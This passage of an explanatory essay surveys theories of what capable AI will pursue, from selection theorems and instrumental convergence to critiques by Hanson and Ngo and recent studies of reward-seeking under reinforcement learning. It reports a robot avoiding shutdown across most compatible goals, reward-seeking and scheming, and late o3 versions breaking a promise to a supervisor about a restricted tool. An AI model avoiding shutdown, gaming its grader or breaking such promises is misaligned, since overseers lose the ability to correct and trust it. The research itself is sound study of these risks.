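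In *Selection Theorems* (2021), the independent researcher John Wentworth proposed a research programme to make arguments of this kind exact. A selection theorem identifies which kinds of agent a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, machine learning or a market. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to the programme, gives the example of a researcher who selects among AI designs by scrapping some and keeping others.

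Wentworth wants to find the type signature of an agent, in the programmer's sense, meaning what its parts are, what passes between them, and how they correspond to the physical system. For example, if an agent's goals are a utility function, as people often assume, the type signature would specify what that function ranks. It might rank the outcomes of bets, states of the world, whole histories, or things that exist only in the agent's own picture of the world. Wentworth hopes that theorems can settle such questions, and that good enough theorems would get researchers most of the way to solving the hardest parts of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

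The programme starts from results on consistent preferences, its leading example of a selection theorem. Wentworth thinks that neither their assumptions nor their conclusions quite fit real agents, and found that they failed when applied to financial markets. The repaired version allows for agents with internal state, which may act on several utility functions at once. For example, suppose a committee acts only when every member agrees. If one member prefers the kitchen and another the lobby, the committee stays where it is. It never goes round in circles, but no single ranking of the two rooms explains why it won't move in either direction.

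Wentworth recommends this general method of taking a theorem, applying it to a real system, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* does this for an older claim about control and models. Biology is another source of ideas. Animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and Wentworth asks whether that could become a theorem about agents in general. The long-term ambition is as broad as Bertalanffy's, since Wentworth expects most of the results to merge eventually into a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency", or perhaps just one. Unlike general systems theory, though, the programme would proceed by proving separate results whose assumptions people can check.

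A recent contribution shows how selection can be strong in one place and absent in another. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers an agent that has to choose between two options with different chances of success. If regret is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses, then

regret = w × (difference between the two chances) / (larger chance),

where w is the probability that the agent picks the worse option. Suppose a training process keeps only agents whose regret is at most 5 per cent. If the options succeed 80 per cent and 20 per cent of the time, a surviving agent can pick the worse one at most about 7 per cent of the time. If they succeed 51 per cent and 49 per cent of the time, an agent that always picks the worse one loses only about 4 per cent, so it survives too. Selection forces agents to tell the first pair apart but not the second.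 Nayebi draws the general conclusion that which structure selection produces depends on which tasks the agents face, and that no theorem can force an agent to make distinctions that its tasks never test.

The argument from selection therefore holds only if wasteful systems do worse during training or competition, better ones are available to replace them, and the process runs long enough to find them. Predicting what a system will do after release also requires that whatever made it successful in training carries over to its new surroundings.

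### What happens near the limits of capability

A third argument is that as a system gets better, the outcome it reaches becomes easier to predict, even if its individual actions don't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated this with chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Suppose the former world champion Garry Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky can't foresee either player's moves. He can only guess what a good move would be, and his guess is the same whoever is about to play. But he can predict that Kasparov will win, and a loss or a draw would count against that prediction. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn but can be confident of getting there.

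Yudkowsky calls a system that allows this sort of prediction an optimization process, and natural selection and human intelligence are both examples. To make the prediction, the passenger needs to know only that the friend wants to get to the airport, plans well and knows the city. With a poor driver, the passenger would also need to know which mistakes the driver tends to make. As drivers get better, such details have less effect on where they end up.

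A reviewer of Wentworth's essay compares this to a result in computer science. Any program that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time needs some minimum number of comparisons in the worst case, whatever the programming language or computer. Three items can come in six orders, for example. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and the program needs at least three. The reviewer hopes for similar theorems about agents and argues that it is often easier to prove what happens in the limit than to describe any particular system short of that limit.

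The analogy shows only that systems near the limit must share what the limit requires. Two sorting programs can both be close to the minimum number of comparisons and still compare the items in quite different orders. The chess prediction also depends on knowing Kasparov's goal and on Kasparov being better than the opponent. If two equally strong chess programs play each other, the winner is hard to predict, however good they are.

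If nobody knows an AI's final goals, the argument from limits implies only that the AI will achieve them. Predicting what it will do along the way requires the argument from usefulness. Bostrom combines the two by arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize what would help it, so people can expect it to pursue convergent goals but can't foresee its particular methods.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

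Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, brought these arguments to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 3*, in the book's online supplement, summarizes the chapter's main claim that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. By wanting, they mean reliably steering towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, which doesn't imply that the machine has feelings. Soares had used the word in the same way in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), which borrows an example from Yudkowsky. If a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals, though nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples.

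The supplement's essay *The Road to Wanting* explains why training would produce such behaviour. A thermostat keeps a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit in many kinds of weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67, it runs the heater indefinitely because it can't detect the fault. A driver who has memorized a list of turns has a similar problem when a road is closed, but one who has learned the map can plan another route and drive between places that were never on the list. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that each small step from fixed responses towards predicting, planning and learning improves performance on a wider range of tasks. Natural selection and AI training both reinforce what improves performance, so both will keep producing systems that behave more as if they want things.

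Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence from animals is mostly illustrative. They describe digger wasps that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied. One kind drags a cricket to its burrow, goes inside to check for problems, then comes out to fetch it. Each time Fabre moved the cricket during the check, the wasp dragged it back and checked the burrow again, forty times in all. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp gave up the extra checks after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know what happens in a wasp's brain, and that their account of how beavers think is speculation.

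The book also tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable. According to *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, training on hard problems gives Sable tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, probe the limits of every problem and never waste a scarce resource. An earlier chapter argues that such a system would prefer a world without people even if what it wanted differed only slightly from what people want.

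This version assumes that training finds general strategies rather than a large collection of narrow ones. It also assumes that a system that learns persistence on set tasks will apply it to goals its developers did not choose. The comparison between the two drivers makes the first assumption plausible, because relying on a memorized list becomes impractical when there are enough possible journeys. It gives much less support to the second, because a driver who knows the map well may still go only where passengers ask.

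### Why defenders reject the comparison with failed frameworks

Zeeman compared dogs with stock markets because both can change suddenly. Defenders of the universal claims say they instead ask what a system must do to succeed, and that it doesn't matter whether successful systems resemble each other in other ways. Omohundro's point about the chess robot, for instance, was that a machine can't win games while it is off, which would be true even if the machine had nothing in common with an animal that fights for its life.

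Yudkowsky and Soares apply the distinction in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, which also shows that they don't expect capable minds to be alike in every way. People investigate the world partly because they enjoy it. An AI would also need to investigate, but it could do so by estimating how useful information would be. The low-battery coffee robot illustrates this. Its best option was a risky trip with an expected utility of 0.5. If it could find out in advance whether the trip would succeed, it would go half the time, for a utility of 1, and stay at the dock the other half, for 0.4, giving it an expected utility of 0.7. The information is therefore worth 0.2, so the robot has a reason to seek it even if it feels no curiosity.

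Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of boredom, happiness and most other human emotions. The chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without enjoying it. An AI that cared only about making titanium cubes would not make itself able to feel happy, because it would use resources on being happy and make fewer cubes. So they predict that capable systems will all do the work that success requires, but often in ways quite unlike how humans do it. They don't regard this as certain in every case, and allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people do.

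Defenders sometimes compare their principles to laws of physics. In Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky likened Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given evidence, to the second law of thermodynamics. If someone is rightly 99 per cent sure of something, they must have had some combination of good starting assumptions and strong evidence. Yudkowsky added, "That's not a normative demand, it's a law." Similarly, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page of the book's supplement, predicts that Stockfish would beat Yudkowsky and Soares because it is better at steering a chessboard. The prediction doesn't depend on Stockfish resembling a human player.

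This reply works well against the comparison with catastrophe theory and general systems theory, which both relied heavily on resemblances, but less well against the comparison with information theory. Shannon's limits also concern what success requires, and psychologists still went wrong when they applied them to experiments that didn't meet the assumptions. A law about success can likewise mislead people who apply it to an AI system without checking that the system faces the task the law describes.

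## The case that these theories claim too much

Sceptics often accept the theorems. They object that supporters apply the theories to machines nobody has built, after barely testing them on the animals, people, firms and programs that already exist. They want people to do that testing before they make forecasts.

### Testing an abstraction close to home

The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in a debate with Yudkowsky at the end of 2008. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would improve abruptly once it could do AI research as people do, because each improvement would help it find the next. Hanson answered in *Test Near, Apply Far* that abstractions are far too easy to invent, and that people should test whether they are useful on subjects they already know a lot about. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could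 forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone with doubts should test the markets on topics that produce many similar forecasts in a short time, and compare them with other methods. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. By this rule, Zeeman would have had to show that his model of a dog's behavior was right before applying his theory to war.

Yudkowsky asked which abstractions, tested before humans existed, would have helped anyone foresee human intelligence. Hanson admitted that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. The rule guards against false theories, but people who follow it may therefore have nothing useful to say about something truly new.

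Yudkowsky also argued that a good fit with familiar cases is weaker evidence for an abstraction than it seems, because several abstractions usually fit the same cases. Suppose computer chips double in speed every eighteen months. Progress might depend on calendar time, or on how long researchers spend thinking. The historical record fits both, because human researchers have always thought at about the same speed. The predictions would differ if the researchers were programs running on the newest chips. If progress depends on calendar time, chips would be four times as fast after three years. If it depends on thinking time, the researchers would need eighteen months for the first doubling, nine for the second and four and a half for the third. These intervals never add up to more than thirty-six months, so speeds would hit some physical limit before the three years were over. Yudkowsky called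 the scenario unrealistic. He meant it to illustrate how drastically growth changes when each improvement speeds up work on the next, but it also shows that two abstractions that fit the same history can make very different predictions.

Another of his examples was a model of economic growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones three at a time. Ten ideas allow 120 combinations and a hundred allow 161,700, so there are soon more than anyone can explore. The model's predictions depend only on this abundance, so data that fit them support the claim that ideas are plentiful but are no evidence that ideas come from combining others in threes. The same objection counts against Yudkowsky's side. People usually pick up banknotes they find in the street. Expected utility theory predicts this, but so does any other theory in which people like money.

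Hanson replied that he was asking for abstractions that researchers had vetted, which is a lower standard than proof. His own abstractions came from fields such as growth economics, where hundreds of people had spent decades comparing theories with data. Yudkowsky then asked how many new assumptions one can add to a vetted model before it no longer counts as vetted. Hanson had extended a standard growth model to an economy of machine workers without considering that the machines might think faster than people. He explained why the model was standard but did not say how far it could be extended, and without such a limit a critic can call any unwelcome model unvetted.

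Hanson returned to the subject in *Vet Abstractions*, which calls the lack of vetting his main criticism of AI risk discussions. He exempts mathematics, where inferences are precise and reliable, so he is objecting to how theorems are applied, not to their proofs. He suggests, among other things, checking related abstractions against each other. The coffee robot example fails such a check, because the power result requires a permanent Off state and the world-model theorem rules one out.

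### Asking for successful predictions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo put a similar demand to Yudkowsky in 2021. Their conversation began with the 2008 forecast. AI had become powerful through larger neural networks and more computing power before any AI was rewriting itself. Yudkowsky said that his argument had been about what happens once AI is advanced enough, and that it still held there, but other things had happened first. Ngo answered that a forecast also needs the premise that nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state such premises aloud. A theory can therefore be right about its own subject and still mislead people about what will happen next.

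Ngo then asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky's examples were familiar facts, such as that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops them making money in one way, they look for another. He compared this to evolutionary psychology. Its most basic prediction, that people enjoy sex, seems too obvious to count as a success, but organisms could in principle have enjoyed rolling down hills instead. Ngo accepted that fitting known facts is evidence for a theory, but he thought people easily overestimate how strongly such facts favour an elegant one. He found it strange that a theory with such strong implications for future machines had predicted nothing new about existing ones, and called this "a particularly large warning sign".

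Yudkowsky thought Ngo was asking for more than was available. He said there are only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and human beings, and people have to reason from those. He added that he was less confident in his view than in thermodynamics.

Ngo has the stronger argument here. Known facts can support a theory, but only to the extent that rival theories would have predicted something else, and Yudkowsky's examples rarely meet that condition. For example, people who follow rough habits would also look for a way round a regulation. Nobody had tested a rival theory, which is one of the six signs.

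Wentworth responded to the exchange with a prediction that biologists could test. A bacterium can often turn substance A into B and B back into A, and doing both at once wastes energy, like the coffee robot circling between rooms. Wentworth predicted that at any time one can assign values to all the substances in a cell's metabolism so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. He knew of no data on whether this holds. He expected some exceptions, where a cell spends energy on something the model leaves out, such as keeping a concentration steady. But if researchers examined an exception and found no such hidden use, he said, that would be a big strike against the theory. Without this condition, a defender could explain away any result. The prediction is also close to home in Hanson's sense, since it is about an organism that biologists can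 grow in a dish.

### Momentum or fitness

Ngo had raised a more general doubt in 2018, about whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Physicists can calculate an object's momentum at everyday speeds by multiplying its mass by its velocity, and can prove theorems about it. Fitness is as useful to biologists, but nobody can write down a simple formula for it, because it depends on almost everything about an organism and its surroundings. Among the finches of Daphne Major, for example, the fittest kind of beak changed with the weather.

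Ngo used "realism about rationality" to mean the view that intelligence is more like momentum than fitness. People with this outlook expect a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, and they think contradictory preferences are a serious defect even when nobody can say what harm they will do. Ngo leaned towards the comparison with fitness, because human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy. He acknowledged that human intelligence copes with many tasks evolution never prepared it for, which might point to a simple core. But animals can also thrive in new environments without fitness being simple.

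He was particularly worried about extrapolating from people to far more intelligent machines. Treating people as consistent agents with beliefs and goals works quite well in daily life. Applying that model to such a machine might be like using Newton's physics in place of Einstein's, which fails only in extreme conditions, or like a caveman reasoning about outer space from everyday experience.

Abram Demski, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suspected that rationality is more like fitness, and said that this hardly affected the case for studying it. Biologists had no formula for fitness either, but they still needed the theory of evolution to explain why different animals have so much in common. He thought researchers should want a similar theory for agents.

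The breeder's equation supports Demski up to a point. It closely predicted the change in the finches' beaks without any information about why deep beaks help. But the Grants first had to measure the survivors and the heritability of beak depth. They could have used the equation to predict little about a species nobody had seen, and anyone making forecasts about future AI is in that position.

After Demski's reply, Ngo restated the dispute as being about how much we can learn about real systems from the limiting case of perfect rationality. Researchers at Demski's institute often started from ideal agents such as AIXI, a mathematical construction by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that would need infinite computing power. Ngo doubted that biologists would have discovered evolution by imagining a perfectly fit organism, one that lived for ever or had endless offspring, and doubted that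 "perfect fitness" means anything. He mentioned Thomas Malthus, whose work influenced Darwin, as a possible counterexample. Malthus had asked what would happen if populations grew unchecked. A population that doubled every 25 years would be about a thousand times as large after 250 years, so something must stop most of the young from surviving.

Demski partly agreed, but described the institute's work as an effort to make the ideal more realistic. One result was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not yet had time to prove or refute, though it still needs enormous computing power. Ngo replied that scaling down the ideal will not help if the ideal itself makes no sense.

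Whether the limiting case is informative depends on the kind of limit. Some limits apply to every system, however poor. For example, every program that sorts by comparing pairs needs a minimum number of comparisons. But a description of a perfect agent applies only to agents that are close to perfect, so anyone applying it to a given machine has to show how close that machine is. The argument that AI will become more predictable as it approaches the limits of capability relies mostly on descriptions of perfect agents.

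### Ngo's search for a scale-free theory

In 2025, after leaving OpenAI, Ngo described his own search for a theory of agency, which is as ambitious as anything he had criticized. He wants the theory to be scale-free, meaning it should apply equally to the parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries. It would unify expected utility maximization with active inference, a neuroscience theory in which a goal is a belief so rigid that the organism acts to make it true. Ngo thinks expected utility theory explains too little about how agents learn new concepts, and that active inference explains too little about how the goals inside one agent compete.

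Ngo proposes that agents consist of smaller agents that bargain with each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and merge into a single expected utility maximizer. On the standard account, its utility function must be a weighted average of theirs. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, each slice adds more utility when it goes to Alice, so she gets the whole cake. If the weights are equal, every division has the same utility, and the merged agent has no reason to prefer a fair one. Alice and Bob would do better to agree that one cuts and the other chooses, a rule that each has an incentive to follow. He suggests that the parts of a mind might settle their differences through similar procedures, with something like a market for predictions, an auction for plans and a vote for values.

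The researcher Cole Wyeth objected that a simple chess program plays well without having parts that bargain with each other. Even when an agent does have parts, knowing about them may not help. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of specialized organisms, but they cooperate so closely that most people think it is a single jellyfish and still predict its behaviour well enough. Ngo answered that the two pictures agree about perfectly optimal agents, but that his better describes imperfect ones, including some far more capable than people. This fits his earlier complaint about limiting cases, so his new project is less of a reversal than it seems.

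Ngo's theory carries some of the risks that the warning signs describe. The central idea of an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, is that dynamics seen in one type of agent often recur in many others. Bertalanffy reasoned in much the same way from growth curves. Words such as "vote" could easily change meaning between a parliament and a neural network. But Ngo plans to look inside neural networks for the patterns of bargaining that the theory predicts and use them to forecast what the networks will do, which would supply an independent measurement. So far the idea is mostly a sketch, and Ngo says it needs much more mathematics.

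### One intelligence or many

Some critics doubt that there is a single thing for such a theory to describe. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disagreements about AI to this doubt. Realists, in the paper's terms, think intelligence is one universal capacity that all systems have to some degree. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of creature and environment, with no common scale. Many researchers fall somewhere in between, often without stating a position.

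A well-known realist definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores an agent by a weighted sum of how well it does in every possible environment. The ranking of agents can depend on the weights. Suppose one animal scores 0.9 in deserts and 0.2 in forests, and another scores 0.5 in deserts and 0.7 in forests. If deserts get three quarters of the weight, the first animal wins by about 0.73 to 0.55. If both environments count equally, the second wins by 0.6 to 0.55. Pluralists deny that there is a correct set of weights.

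Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the dispute with desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distances and directions they travel. An ant that has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north heads straight back along a 50-metre line. In a forest full of obstacles, an animal that navigates by landmarks would do better. Realists say that both animals solve one problem, path planning, in different ways. Pluralists answer that the problem exists only in the mind of the person analysing the animals.

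That answer is weak in the ant's case. When experimenters move a homing ant ten metres east, it tends to run to a spot about ten metres east of its nest. Anyone who treats the ant as calculating a route home can predict this mistake. The abstract description is therefore useful for prediction, but its success with navigation is no reason to expect a single formula for intelligence as a whole.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a problem too. If every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. The sceptics' position then shows the sign "fits any outcome" as well. Both camps can also explain the same evidence about AI. When larger models improve at many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence and pluralists see better performance on particular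 tests. But a single language model can write programs, translate and solve mathematical problems, and this breadth is awkward for the strongest forms of pluralism.

Much of the pluralist critique would not refute the universal claims about AI. An ant cannot carry food home if it is dead, and a chess robot cannot win games while it is off, even if their abilities cannot be measured on a common scale. Pluralism is a stronger objection to arguments that treat intelligence as a single quantity and infer from a machine's high score in some areas that it would outmanoeuvre people in all others.

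### Whether influence has outrun the argument

Thorstad's 2026 paper finds both the informal arguments and the theorems about power too weak to support the catastrophic forecast. He also argues that the unprecedented concern governments and donors have shown about existential risk from AI should have a correspondingly strong argument behind it. As examples of that concern, he cites the international summit that British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that works on such risks), and SB 1047, a safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024.

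These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The money came from one donor's gift of cryptocurrency in 2021, though it attracted press attention only in 2024. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed a narrower law, which mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators can support such measures without knowing about instrumental convergence. The declaration from Sunak's summit mentioned loss of control, but also the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and in biotechnology, which would be a concern even if AI never sought power.

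More burdensome policies also need stronger arguments. A city can reasonably inspect a dam because of a modest chance that it is unsafe, but would need much better evidence to evacuate the valley. Disclosure rules and government testing are closer to inspection, and testing may produce the evidence that sceptics want. A long halt to AI development would be closer to evacuation, and Thorstad's complaint is strongest against such proposals when they rest mainly on the argument from power.

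The charge that these theories spread ahead of their results is better supported by public forecasts than by law. In 2021 Yudkowsky said he was less confident in his theory than he would be in thermodynamics, and the only predictions he could offer Ngo were ones most people would have made anyway. Four years later he and Soares published a book about superhuman AI titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The theory's record of predictions about utility maximizers did not justify such a categorical title. The charge is therefore fair against the boldest claims about power, but only partly fair against the policies governments have adopted.

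Even where the charge is fair, it does not affect whether the theories are true, only how much weight to give other people's agreement with them. Thorstad notes that many leading researchers have signed statements of concern. Their agreement would be strong evidence if most of them had tested the theories independently, but it adds little to the arguments if many relied on the same few. People who cannot assess the theories themselves therefore have reason to discount the theories' popularity, while those who can should look at the assumptions and the tests.

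## The case for narrower laws tied to how a system is trained

Some researchers take a position between these two. They think general results about AI behaviour are possible, but only if they are conditional on how a system is trained. On this view, nobody can say what all capable AI will pursue, but it may be possible to predict how common a tendency will become if developers start from a given model and reward it in a given way. The breeder's equation and Nayebi's theorems about selection are conditional in the same way.

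Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* gives a practical reason for this approach. Apollo had specialized in testing models for scheming (roughly, covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Tests of today's models can't be used to predict what the next generation will do, so Apollo now ranks them second to studying how trends in training, such as reinforcement learning on longer tasks, shape behaviour.

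### Which goals training leaves open

Turner and colleagues' results about power concern reward functions in general, but a trained machine's goals are not a random sample of all possible goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked how much of the power result still holds once training has ruled out some goals. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they treat as a reward function that may differ from the one its trainers used. The "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

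One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, so the agent's behavior fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The same ambiguity applies to shutdown. Suppose engineers train the coffee robot in one building and then move it to another, from which it can't return. The new building has four rooms where the robot could settle, and an Off state that it never visited in training. The rewards of these five states made no difference in training, so shuffling them gives another compatible goal. If switching off is best under one goal, swapping the rewards of Off and any room makes staying on best, because the robot would collect the larger reward repeatedly in the room but only once in Off. Each goal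 that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to four others that don't, and the robot avoids shutdown under at least four fifths of the compatible goals. With n such rooms the fraction is at least n/(n + 1), provided the robot gives enough weight to the future.

The proof relies on a theorem from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022). The theorem covers many ways of making decisions besides optimal ones, as long as changing the rewards can redirect the agent's choices.

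The fraction becomes a probability only if training picks at random from the compatible goals, and it probably doesn't. For example, the goal of running to the end of familiar levels and standing still in new ones fits the CoinRun training perfectly, but the agent didn't learn it. Krakovna and Kramar would like others to relax the assumption of random choice, as well as the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all. The theorem also doesn't apply if developers make shutdown a routine part of training, because the robot would then have visited Off.

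Tarsney notes that results depending on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to the claim that power is useful across a wide range of both. This is a fair objection to using the theorem as evidence for a universal claim. The theorem is easier to defend as a conditional statement, because researchers can check each assumption separately. They need to replace the weakest one, the random choice, with an account of how training makes some tendencies common and others rare.

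### How a trait spreads during reinforcement learning

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a framework for this, called Trait Selection Decomposition, on 3 December 2026. According to Apollo Research, its measurements give people a shared basis for testing the qualitative arguments that have dominated the discussion so far. The researchers say they have verified the framework empirically across several training set-ups.

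The basic arithmetic of selection is older and comes from evolutionary theory. The replicator equation says

change in p = p × (q − v),

where p is the share of a population that has a trait, q is the average payoff of those that have it, and v is the average payoff of the whole population. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) derives it for a very large population in which individuals meet at random and are more likely to copy those that do well. In reinforcement learning, the population is the range of attempts that a model might make at a task.

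Suppose that in 10 per cent of its attempts, a model thinks about what its grader, the automated process that scores its work, will reward. Those attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time and the rest succeed 60 per cent of the time, for an average of 62 per cent. One round of training raises the share of attempts with this trait by 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.62) = 0.018, to 11.8 per cent, and another round raises it to 13.9 per cent. Growth is fastest when half the attempts have the trait, and slows as the trait becomes nearly universal. If both kinds of attempt succeeded equally often, the share would stay at 10 per cent however long training continued.

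Practical training methods depart from this equation in ways that matter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for GRPO, a method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā.

Here Δθ is how much a behaviour's log-weight, which governs how likely the model is to produce it, rises with each batch of training. The share of attempts that show the behaviour is π, their average score relative to the others is Ā, and κη is a single constant for the speed of learning under a given training recipe. If κη is 1 and Ā is 0.9, the log-weight of a behaviour found in 10 per cent of attempts rises by 0.09 per batch, but that of one found in 1 per cent rises by only 0.009. The rarer behaviour may therefore barely grow, whereas under the replicator equation two equally successful rare behaviours would grow by about the same percentage. Geodesic's *Toy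 models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores similar "rich-get-richer" effects, which depend heavily on the model that developers start with.

Beam's developers used the idea to make forecasts. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to its frequency afterwards, but some behaviours changed dramatically. Predictions improved when the developers also considered how much the reward favoured each behaviour. They compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs.

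*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) starts from the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄.

Here, z is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, w is how much training amplifies that attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is selection, and its covariance, Cov, is positive if training tends to amplify the attempts that show more of the trait. The second term is transmission, where E is an average over all attempts and Δz is how far an attempt's own trait score shifts as the model changes. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems while tracking three features of its internal activity. At the start, one feature correlated with correct answers, one with wrong answers and one with neither. To isolate selection, they also ran the experiment with the trait scores held fixed.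 A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated which way it would move, but the size and course of the change could differ between features.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Their main example is reward-seeking, the tendency to work out what the grader rewards and act on that.

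Some invented figures show why this might happen. Suppose developers run 1,000 rounds of training. If they divide them among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets 100 rounds of practice. If they divide them among 500, it gets two. The habit of asking what the grader will reward is useful in every environment, so practice in one carries over to the others. If a round in another environment is worth half a round in the environment itself, the habit gets the equivalent of 550 rounds per environment when there are 10 environments and 501 when there are 500. Going from 10 environments to 500 therefore cuts each trick's practice by 98% and the habit's by about 9%.

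Alexander Meinke, who co-wrote the framework, had earlier explored the question with a simplified model in *Physics of RL*. On each attempt, the system either reasons about reward or doesn't, and it has a separate skill level for each approach that rises with use. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more successful and the alternative doesn't catch up quickly, or if the two start equal and reward-seeking improves much faster. With many environments, reward-seeking takes over once their diversity passes a critical level, which is higher the rarer reward-seeking is in the starting system.

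These results depend on the assumptions that reward-seeking is more successful on average and that skill at it transfers at least as well as ordinary skills do. Meinke calls several of the model's other assumptions unrealistic. One of these is that getting better at doing a task directly does not help with attempts that also involve thinking about reward.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore mostly strengthen the general skills that developers want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. Variety may also fail to produce a general strategy. According to *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a model trained on a sequence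 of different objectives can end up with conditional policies, behaving differently in different kinds of environment. Whether a model learns a general strategy or conditional policies depends partly on how easily it can tell the environments apart.

An experiment could settle this last disagreement. Researchers could keep the amount of training fixed, vary both the number of environments and how distinct they look, and see when a single strategy takes over.

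### Measuring reward-seeking in versions of o3

Such an experiment needs a measure of reward-seeking other than high reward, because a model that simply does what its developers intend will usually score well too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed one by changing what models believe about their graders. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

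grader gap = rate(G likes f, D dislikes f) − rate(G dislikes f, D likes f).

The rate is how often a copy's work shows feature f, here list comprehensions, instead of the alternative. G is the grader and D is the opposing authority, here the developers. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preference and negative if it follows the developers'. The two preferences must conflict because, if the documents mentioned only the grader's, a model might start writing list comprehensions because it inferred that users liked them too, or because the documents mentioned them so often.

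The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations and three choices of coding style, the average grader gap tended to rise during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. Later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general.

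A test of honesty gave more worrying results. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish its task without that tool. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these figures, based on about 300 trials per condition:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
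|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before reading any of the documents. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it much more honest, while the opposite set had little effect. Both sets reduced promise-breaking in the early version, and the researchers think this is because all the documents drew attention to honesty. That shared effect complicates comparisons with the original models, but it doesn't explain why the gap between the two copies was so much larger late in training.

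Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose dispositions they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each favored the authority it had been trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks for reward. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less for another model, which Redwood judged to have learned cheating less thoroughly.

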